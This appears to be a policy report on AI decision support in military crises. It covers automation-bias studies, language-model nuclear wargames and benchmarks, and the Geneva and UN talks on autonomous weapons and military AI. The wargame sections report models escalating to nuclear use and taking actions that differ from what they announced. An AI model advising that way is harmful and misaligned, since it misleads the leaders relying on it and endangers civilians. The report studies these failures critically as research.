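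*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which people used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and officers in a hurry might switch them off. The task was also very different from choosing military targets.

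A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice and to miss events the automation had not flagged. Two people at the same screen can reassure each other. If they worked separately and a target needed approval from both, they would certainly stop more mistakes. With the error rates in the invented example, they would together approve only about 6% of the wrong recommendations they had each doubted at first, but also only 25% of the right ones. Rejecting so many right recommendations may be acceptable when the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, but much less so when they are missiles already in flight.

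Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research links time pressure to automation bias, so giving reviewers more time should help. Their own experiment can't show how much, because the harder rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. Extra time is useful only if reviewers have fresh evidence to check, and the old target file on the Minab school contained none.

### From a survey to a crisis staff

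Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms no one. In a real crisis, fear of killing civilians might make officers more cautious, as it apparently did in the Israeli study. Exhaustion and deadlines might instead make them accept whatever the screen shows. Real staff also work in groups, report to superiors who may want a particular answer, and use the same system for months. It is hard to say whether these differences would on balance increase or reduce automation bias.

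Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, would identify aircraft, and they see no reason why ordinary adults would do it differently. They also argue that the public is often a reasonable stand-in for leaders, because leaders haven't had decades to develop special habits for using AI. The first argument is weaker now that cadets have done much better than civilians of the same age. The second may be right about attitudes to AI, but a head of government also has advisers who can challenge a forecast before it reaches her.

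The West Point researchers call their findings limited and want similar tests on sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. They also point out that a military could cause the same harm by ordering staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, even if no individual were biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Lushenko concedes that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis, but he thinks senior officers probably apply similar standards to AI in tactics and in strategy. Shereshevsky calls the Israeli experiment a single study with clear limitations. He adds, fairly, that the common claim that humans rubber-stamp AI targets is often made without experimental support.

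None of these experiments tested a threat forecast. Cadets could check the advice against a picture of the aircraft, but leaders cannot check a forecast against a picture of an attack that has not happened yet. The closest equivalent is the hard rounds, in which a feature was completely hidden. The West Point team excluded these rounds from its error rates because participants could not check the advice. In the nine-country study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers on AI advice in the harder rounds. This suggests that leaders may rely more on a forecast when they are less able to judge it.

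Armed forces could get better evidence from their own exercises. They could give a full crisis staff a mixture of true and false alerts, with realistic false-alarm rates, and record who questions each one and whether the objection reaches the commander. To measure errors of omission, they would also need to include attacks that the software misses. They should keep the exercise data well away from the live warning system, because a mix-up of the two caused the false alarm of 1979.

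## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

Exercises with a full crisis staff are slow and expensive, so many researchers have instead tested language models alone, describing an invented crisis to a model and recording what it chooses. The best-known of these tests is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had three models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google.

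### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The models played 21 games, six between each pair and one between each model and a copy of itself. Games lasted up to 40 turns, and both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an action, and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the one announced.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models read only a description of each option, while Payne used a number for scoring. Some of the rungs were:

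| Value | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 30 | Impose comprehensive sanctions |
| 70 | Advance on the ground under sustained bombardment |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
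| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threats of a strategic strike in 76%. Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against a copy of itself as two. Claude reached 450 or higher on the ladder in 12 of its appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini was the only model to choose it, and did so once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, but the game's accident rule, which occasionally raises a nuclear-level move by one to three rungs, raised it to all-out war (1000). No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder.

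King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), described the 95% as threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) described it as the share of games in which somebody used nuclear weapons. The paper reports 95% both for games in which at least one side used nuclear weapons and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The figure for use may be a little too high, because the band counted as use, from 450 upwards, includes two rungs, 850 and 950, that are only threats. Payne seems to count three occasions on which a state made such a threat before any nuclear use. If those were in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true share would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

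### What the deadlines did

Nine games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn limit, and 12 had a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of its eight appearances when there was. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it almost too cautious.

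However, the deadline games also had more alarming stories. In one, the side holding more territory on turn 15 won all the mining rights. In another, losing meant the end of the regime, and the briefing included the line "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each story both with and without a deadline would have done much to separate them.

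One of the deadline stories was a threat forecast, a briefing that warned with high confidence that the rival might launch a massive nuclear strike within hours and added that whoever struck first would probably survive. A separate profile of the rival rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, "with significant gaps". Claude noticed the gaps, began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. Gemini, which apparently received the same briefing, launched an all-out attack on turn 4. Its opponent had already used nuclear weapons by then, so Gemini was not reacting to the forecast alone. One game each is also far too little to show that Claude generally doubts forecasts and Gemini generally believes them.

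The models' forecasts are also relevant, because a staff might well ask a model to predict an adversary's actions. Their predictions of the rival's next move came within 50 points 51% to 66% of the time. They were too low by 200 points or more in 6% to 11% of cases, and some of those cases were decisive. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, but that restraint was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do on the most important turn.

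### How researchers score escalation

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier wargame that used a different scoring scale. One model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days and chose each nation's moves from 27 actions. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of this game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) and explained the scoring, which runs from −2 for a peaceful move to 60 for a nuclear attack.

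An average score can make a day with a nuclear attack look about half as bad as a day of ordinary hostility. Suppose each of eight nations takes one action on a given day. One launches a nuclear attack, which scores 60, and the other seven open peace talks, which score −2 each. The total is 60 − 14 = 46, so the average per nation is 46 ÷ 8 = 5.75. The average was 11.1 on the last day of the basic version of Elbaum and Panter's rerun, although nuclear attacks were rare in that version. Anyone using average scores should also check how many nuclear attacks there were and how bad the worst day was.

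Payne's ladder has a different problem, which is that its lower rungs are close together and its upper rungs are far apart. Payne counts a model's action as matching its announcement if the two are within 50 points of each other. A leader who announces sanctions (30) and then sends in ground troops under bombardment (70) passes this test, because the gap is only 40 points. A leader who threatens cities (850) and then issues a final warning (950) fails, although the action is only one rung higher than the announcement. Payne describes Claude as reliable at low stakes because its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but the test is easy to pass at that end of the ladder.

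A single escalation score cannot capture everything a commander has to consider. A strike on a remote radar station might get the same score as one on a barracks beside a school. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also tries to measure legal risk and civilian harm.

### Playing a leader and advising one

A fair objection to Payne's game is that nobody plans to put a language model in charge of a country. Payne acknowledges this, and most nuclear powers promise that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A model playing a leader chooses moves to win, whereas an adviser has to help someone else choose, and that person can ignore the advice.

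In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task closer to an adviser's job, which was to recommend a course of action to a state. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, the options were no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

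This rate is far below Payne's 95%, but his figure is per game and theirs is per answer. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference in units, and the rest could come from differences in the rivalry, the winning conditions or the models.

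The exact task also seems to matter a great deal. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, counted how often models launched in scenarios labelled "balanced", "dominant" and "desperate". GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| What researchers asked GPT-5.2 to do | What it did |
|---|---|
| Play a leader against another model | Reached 450 or higher in nine of 14 appearances, but never chose all-out nuclear war |
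| Recommend one of five levels of escalation | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Respond to a scenario in which it could launch | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, shows a similar contrast. It chose to launch in 83% to 100% of Touchent's runs but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. A headline about how often "AI" chooses nuclear war therefore mostly describes the results of one experiment.

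Models can also change their advice according to what a leader wants, sometimes by opposing it. In a business experiment, *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a vice-president on whether to put more money into an earlier investment. When the investment had gone well and the vice-president wanted to put in more, the model supported doing so in only 5.6% of cases, compared with about 86% when she wanted to move the money elsewhere. Business investment is very different from military command, but the result suggests that crisis software could be tested by changing only the leader's stated preference and checking whether the advice changes.

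The objection is correct that Payne's figures do not predict what a model would advise, but that does not mean advisory use is safe. An adviser that misjudges the adversary can mislead a leader without recommending anything. A recommendation can also affect a decision even if the leader is free to reject it, though the evidence on how much people rely on such advice is mixed. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that offers nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal.

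### Asking the same question again

A leader who receives one recommendation will probably assume that the software would give it again. In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain part of this, but such a small change shouldn't determine whether a government threatens nuclear war.

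Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, let models answer in their own words. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness between runs did. Some of the resulting plans had little or nothing in common. The choice of language can also have an effect. In Touchent's balanced and dominant scenarios, three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 runs in English and 5 of 180 in Japanese.

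Some differences in advice between countries are legitimate. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that states have different nuclear doctrines, so the difference isn't necessarily bias. The pattern also depends on the question. An earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven older models on foreign policy in general. They tended to recommend force more readily to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

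Elbaum and Panter are more optimistic, because careful prompt wording may prevent the escalation that careless wording can cause. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and added an instruction of under 50 words to think privately about ways to de-escalate. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks stopped. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, nearly halved the score. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

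The result supports better instructions more than it supports fewer restrictions. If 50 words of instructions can make a model less aggressive, a different 50 might well make it more aggressive, and the leader who reads the advice would normally see neither set. The game also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always recommended waiting would score very well, even though it would be a disastrous adviser during a real attack.

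### Missing options and imaginary stakes

In Payne's game, the side on the higher rung gains territory, and a large enough gain ends the game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such rules reward aggression. One rule in particular favours crossing the nuclear threshold, because a threat against cities counts for much less territory until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. The models' input included the changes in territory but not the point values.

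The available options also affect what models recommend in the benchmarks. In the 2025 study, when the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 recommended it for the United States and Britain more than half the time. When there was a third option, usually a threat of force, it mostly chose that. The nuclear benchmark had no options for consulting an ally, signalling privately or asking for more information, although these are often sensible responses to an uncertain warning. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined or qualified the listed options, so the original list was restrictive but not unreasonable.

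Simulations can't reproduce the fear of a real crisis. None of the victory conditions in Payne's game depends on civilian deaths, and a model faces no real consequences for destroying a city. A model may also recognise that the story is a game and play to win. Human wargamers don't face real consequences either, so comparing them with models in the same game would help. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, criticise the alarming headlines that such experiments produced. The criticism is fair, but a model's restraint in a game is no better evidence about a real crisis than its aggression.

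### What newer models changed

All five models in the 2024 wargame, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players first or to state the team's actions directly. The simulated players hardly engaged with one another, a serious defect in a model of a crisis meeting.

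The models of 2026 reason about strategy much more fluently than earlier ones. The three in Payne's study tracked their rivals' reputations, bluffed, and justified their moves in terms a strategist would recognise. GPT-5.2 described the nuclear strikes it chose on turn 19 as "strictly limited to military targets". A sudden escalation now comes with a good explanation, so a tired adviser may find it harder to reject.

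It is much less clear whether newer models escalate less, because these studies used different games, options and scores, and none ran the 2024 and 2026 models through the same crisis. The models are still inconsistent. All three companies have released newer models since Payne's study, as he expected, so his percentages are already partly out of date.

### Results that would justify a rule

The case for requiring alternatives is already fairly good. The same model often gives both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question, so a single recommendation can hide serious disagreement among the model's answers. A headquarters could run each question several times, shuffling the options and varying the wording, and show the leader every course of action that came up. It could also require the list to include options that the benchmark did not offer, such as waiting for another satellite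 pass or calling the other government.

Agreement between runs of the same model would not confirm its advice, because their shared training could lead them all to the same error. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation in the nuclear benchmark, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of those answers.

A ban on models recommending strikes needs stronger evidence. Researchers would have to show that models recommend force more often than experts who see the same evidence, and that staff choose force more often after reading the advice. Jensen and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with human ones or test what people did with the recommendations, and they want future studies to do both. For conventional strikes, a ban now would also deprive commanders of a quick comparison of lawful options, which they legitimately want.

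A ban on recommending nuclear strikes could be reasonable even before that evidence arrives. The possible harm is enormous, and the benchmark's models recommended nuclear use so rarely that a staff would lose little. But a ban that covered only nuclear use would miss nuclear threats, which the models recommended far more often. Software could also lead a leader to order a strike without recommending one, by describing an exercise as an attack.

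The most useful experiment for threat forecasts would vary the warning. Researchers could give a model the same crisis with a 19% chance of attack and then with an 80% chance, or add a second report based on the same satellite images as the first. A good adviser should be more cautious about force at 19% than at 80% and should give the second report little weight. If a model recommended the same strike in every version, a headquarters would have good reason to bar it from recommending strikes, even if it had seemed restrained in other tests.

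## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A headquarters can bar its own software from recommending strikes, but binding other countries would require an international agreement. The one governments have worked on longest, in Geneva, concerns autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. In November they gave themselves two more years to write rules for these weapons and left open whether the rules will be binding.

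### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The limits are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and each country decides which protocols to join. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol, which would bind only the countries that ratified it.

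The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Any deal is therefore likely to be weak, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. But the rule also keeps the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up that participation when they concluded separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. None of the four countries has joined either treaty.

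A majority can bypass the consensus rule, at least to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, explains how in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party may propose a protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. In August the coalition counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft then under discussion, one more than the minimum. Some of them might not want to do so over American and Russian objections, though. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the Convention, by consensus, so an objector that attended could again claim a veto.

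### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group worked through a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

In September 2025, delegations disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and others considered the word unnecessary because humanitarian law doesn't distinguish between weapons by whether they kill, but it stayed in. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Singapore's Liu listed the definition among the main disagreements that autumn and thought the group might well fail to reach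 consensus.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". To meet the definition, the combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, all without intervention.

The key words in the version that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 are "is capable of". Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of these words, and the United Nations has an automatic transcript. They refer to what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. The US directive on autonomous weapons is looser here, because a weapon's class also depends on what the Defense Department intends.

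He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to mark an exception. The people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must "have themselves determined" the group, for instance by identifying a particular formation. As under the US directive, a category such as all launchers of a certain model is not specific enough.

### What delegations took out of the text

The following week, In den Bosch presented the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also records in an automatic transcript. The elements combine prohibitions with regulations. People must exercise judgment and control over the weapons to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. States should also reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and keep people responsible for its use.

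Italy's delegate said people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". That presumably includes setting a weapon's limits before launch and not intervening afterwards. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control. Cuba regretted that the text did not include the word "meaningful".

An earlier draft, from July, was stricter. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its contents paragraph by paragraph, and delegates' statements in September indicate what happened to them:

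| Subject | July draft | September text, as delegates described it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Brazil: the text does not recognise this prohibition |
| How the weapon functions | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Brazil and Cuba: these requirements deleted; the chair: people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
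| Human judgment and control | Four specific measures | Brazil: a baseline of measures; Panama: practical guidance missing |

Austria complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name them, but *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Of the deletions, the loss of traceability probably matters most for decision support, because traceability could have given investigators a way to find out why a system had picked a target.

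The ICRC had wanted two additions even to the July draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The other was a rule from earlier drafts that would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon detects it. The school in Minab, once part of a naval base, had also gone from military to civilian use, though over years.

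None of the agreed elements is binding. Türkiye also recorded its understanding that every "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has.

### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. All but North Korea are parties to the Convention, and any of those four could block a mandate in Geneva.

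The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st, after an all-night session. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

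The opponents differed in what they wanted. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. The United States had praised the new definition and asked for several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also preferred further deliberation to negotiation. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

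Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. Ukraine is fighting a war with drones, so its position is evidence against the idea that only states with no use for such weapons want rules.

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the compromise depended on replacing it. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", while English-language reports give "elaborate". The difference is probably due to translation. The Turkish outlet Anews quotes Thöni as saying that the parties had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument".

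The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The group's earlier task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). Now it is to write the instrument itself. The new mandate's word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. But that committee's task was explicitly to produce a convention, while the Geneva group's is to produce an "instrument", which could turn out to be a political declaration.

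The expert group will work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. An Anews explainer describes the group's subject as applying and implementing humanitarian law for autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. This wording is close to what the United States requested in September. It is a better fit for governments that want to clarify existing law than for the ICRC, which wants new prohibitions.

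Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the group has a clearer task and a date, but if it makes its recommendation by consensus, as it has so far, one government can still keep the word "binding" out of it.

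### The list of launchers

Even if a binding protocol emerges in 2028 with the September definition intact, it would probably not cover the software that lists country B's rocket launchers for a person to approve. That software identifies targets and arguably selects them, but it does not engage them, and at a headquarters it is hardly part of a "functionally integrated combination" with a weapon. For the same reasons, the protocol would probably not have applied to the Minab strike.

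The software might still matter in two ways. First, engineers might connect it to a missile battery whose crew must press a key before each launch, unless a setting switches that step off. The battery is then capable of attacking without intervention, even if no crew has ever used the setting. On the chair's reading, the whole combination would count as an autonomous weapon, including the software that makes the list. Governments would certainly argue about this, because an approval step may be a few lines of code, and an engineer could remove it from many systems that nobody thinks of as autonomous.

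The other way is through the exception for a specific group of targets. Suppose the software lists 40 launchers, an officer approves the list in a few seconds, and a swarm of drones sets out to find them. If the officer only accepted a list he could not check, one could say that the software determined the group, so the exception does not apply and the drones are autonomous weapons. A government that wanted the exception would reply that approving the list counts as determining the group. The chair's words can support either reading, and his example does not settle the question because it involves a formation that people had identified.

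Even a favourable answer would achieve little. The protocol would require human judgment and control, but people may exercise these indirectly, and no delegation described a minimum standard for reviewing a target.

### The forecast

The forecast of an attack within 24 hours is an easier case. The definition excludes it, as the US directive does, unless someone connects it directly to a launcher.

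If a commander switched a ship's defences to automatic because of the forecast, the protocol would require people to understand what those weapons might do, but not to check whether the attack was really coming.

Changing the definition would not fully solve this, because the agreed elements tie human judgment to the law that applies in armed conflict. When a president is deciding whether to strike first, there may be no armed conflict yet. The legality of starting one depends on the UN Charter, which the Geneva group does not deal with.

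### Whether to widen the scope

The case for including decision support is strongest for target lists. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots links military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza and calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But in the best-known reports from both places, people approved the strikes. Governments could also comply with a protocol that covers only autonomous weapons by adding a 20-second approval step and leaving the rest of the system as it is, which would do very little for the civilians at risk.

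However, the definition took more than a decade to negotiate, and the United States valued it partly because it was not too broad. Delegations with a veto would not accept even the words "reliable" and "predictable" for weapons that attack by themselves, so they are unlikely to accept rules for the software that their staffs use every day to sort images, read reports and plan fuel deliveries. India already worries that rules might hinder legitimate research. A party could also object that the Convention is about weapons and that a spreadsheet of targets is not a weapon.

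Widening the scope seems risky even if, as its supporters might argue, Russia will probably block a binding text. There seems to be more hope for the United States, which has at least asked for more detailed work, and roughly 100 countries want a protocol. If consensus fails in 2028, those countries may write their own treaty, and a definition that almost everyone has accepted would be a good start for it. Singapore's warning applies to that treaty as well, because rules would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons refused to join.

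Geneva is therefore the wrong place to deal with forecasts. On target lists, a government could record its own understanding of the text, as Türkiye did in September without needing anyone's consent. This would be a much smaller step than a new definition. The government could state that personnel have not "themselves determined" a group of targets if they merely approved a list that they had neither the time nor the evidence to check. The statement would not bind the United States or Russia, but it would make them say whether they disagree, and the experts have two years of meetings in which to ask them.

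## International proposals that cover decision support directly

The Geneva group deals only with weapons, but governments have also agreed on several legally non-binding texts about all kinds of military AI. In principle, these texts cover threat forecasts and target lists.

| Text | Most relevant wording for decision support | Support | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | People remain responsible for decisions they make with AI | About 60 states, including China | Endorsed it |
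| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Users of military AI should have training that reduces automation bias | Nearly 60 states, but not China or Russia | Wrote it |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Staff should be able to understand and trace what AI produces | About 60 states, but not China | Endorsed it |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | The Secretary-General should collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons | 165 to 2 in committee, with 6 abstentions | Voted for it |
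| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | States should meet for three days to discuss his report | 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions | Voted against it |
| A Coruña document, February 2026 | Governments should share information on how they oversee military AI, where security allows | About 35 of the 85 states present | Did not sign |

### The American declaration

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. When promoting it, the department said that military AI includes decision-support systems for leaders at every level. Under the declaration, states should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. Each system should have a well-defined purpose and pass tests for it, and the state's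 defence staff should be able to audit the system's data sources and methods.

The clause on training is the most useful one for a forecast. It calls for people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits well enough to judge when to rely on it. An intelligence chief who briefs a president on an alert should therefore know how often the model raises false alerts. But states don't have to show that their training works.

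The February version also called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The November version omitted that sentence, which was the declaration's only specific reference to the information a leader receives before a nuclear decision.

The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn from the declaration, though it has turned against most other international work on the subject. At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, as the Russian outlet CNews (2026) reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and suggested that the opposing view served big powers that wanted to keep their technological lead.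 The American position does not strictly contradict the declaration, since a government can keep a voluntary promise about its own forces while refusing UN supervision, but it leaves the declaration without an active sponsor.

### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, called REAIM. In the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague, states acknowledged that AI can shape decisions as well as carry them out. This acknowledgement applies to forecasts, which most rules about weapons do not cover.

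The Seoul blueprint of 2024 says that the relevant staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. An analyst who can trace two alerts can check whether both came from the same satellite images. The blueprint also includes the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had dropped.

The third summit, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to press reports, only about 35 governments signed its outcome document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. About 60 had accepted the Seoul document, but each summit produced a new text, so the drop doesn't prove that governments abandoned what they had accepted in Seoul. Still, the summits offer little except political pressure, and they now put less of it on the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

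### What the General Assembly has done

The UN was slower to take up military AI outside weapons. In Resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views with "a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in the First Committee.

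António Guterres published the resulting report in June 2025. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) count 31 member states among those that sent him their views. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn responses from 73. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to write about them.

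Many contributors thought the risks of miscalculation and unintended escalation were greatest when AI supports decisions to use force. One of the 11 priorities that states listed for further talks is AI that "directly" supports combat operations, which would cover Maven but perhaps not a forecast given to a cabinet before any combat. Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states, and encouraged regional confidence-building measures.

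Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* is one of the few contributions that focus on decision support. The Canadian peace institute warns of "rubber-stamping" and calls for norms, regulations and training that counter automation bias. It also complains that outsiders don't know how often operators reject a system's recommendations. That number would be hard to interpret, because a low rejection rate could mean that the software is good or that operators don't check its recommendations.

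In resolution 80/58, the Assembly urged states to deal with the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranged the three-day meeting. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted no. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs and put on record that it does not accept obligations from human rights law in armed conflict, including for AI (India, 2025).

### Geneva in June, New York in October

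The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) describes it in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants named Maven and discussed its role in Iran, along with software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgment.

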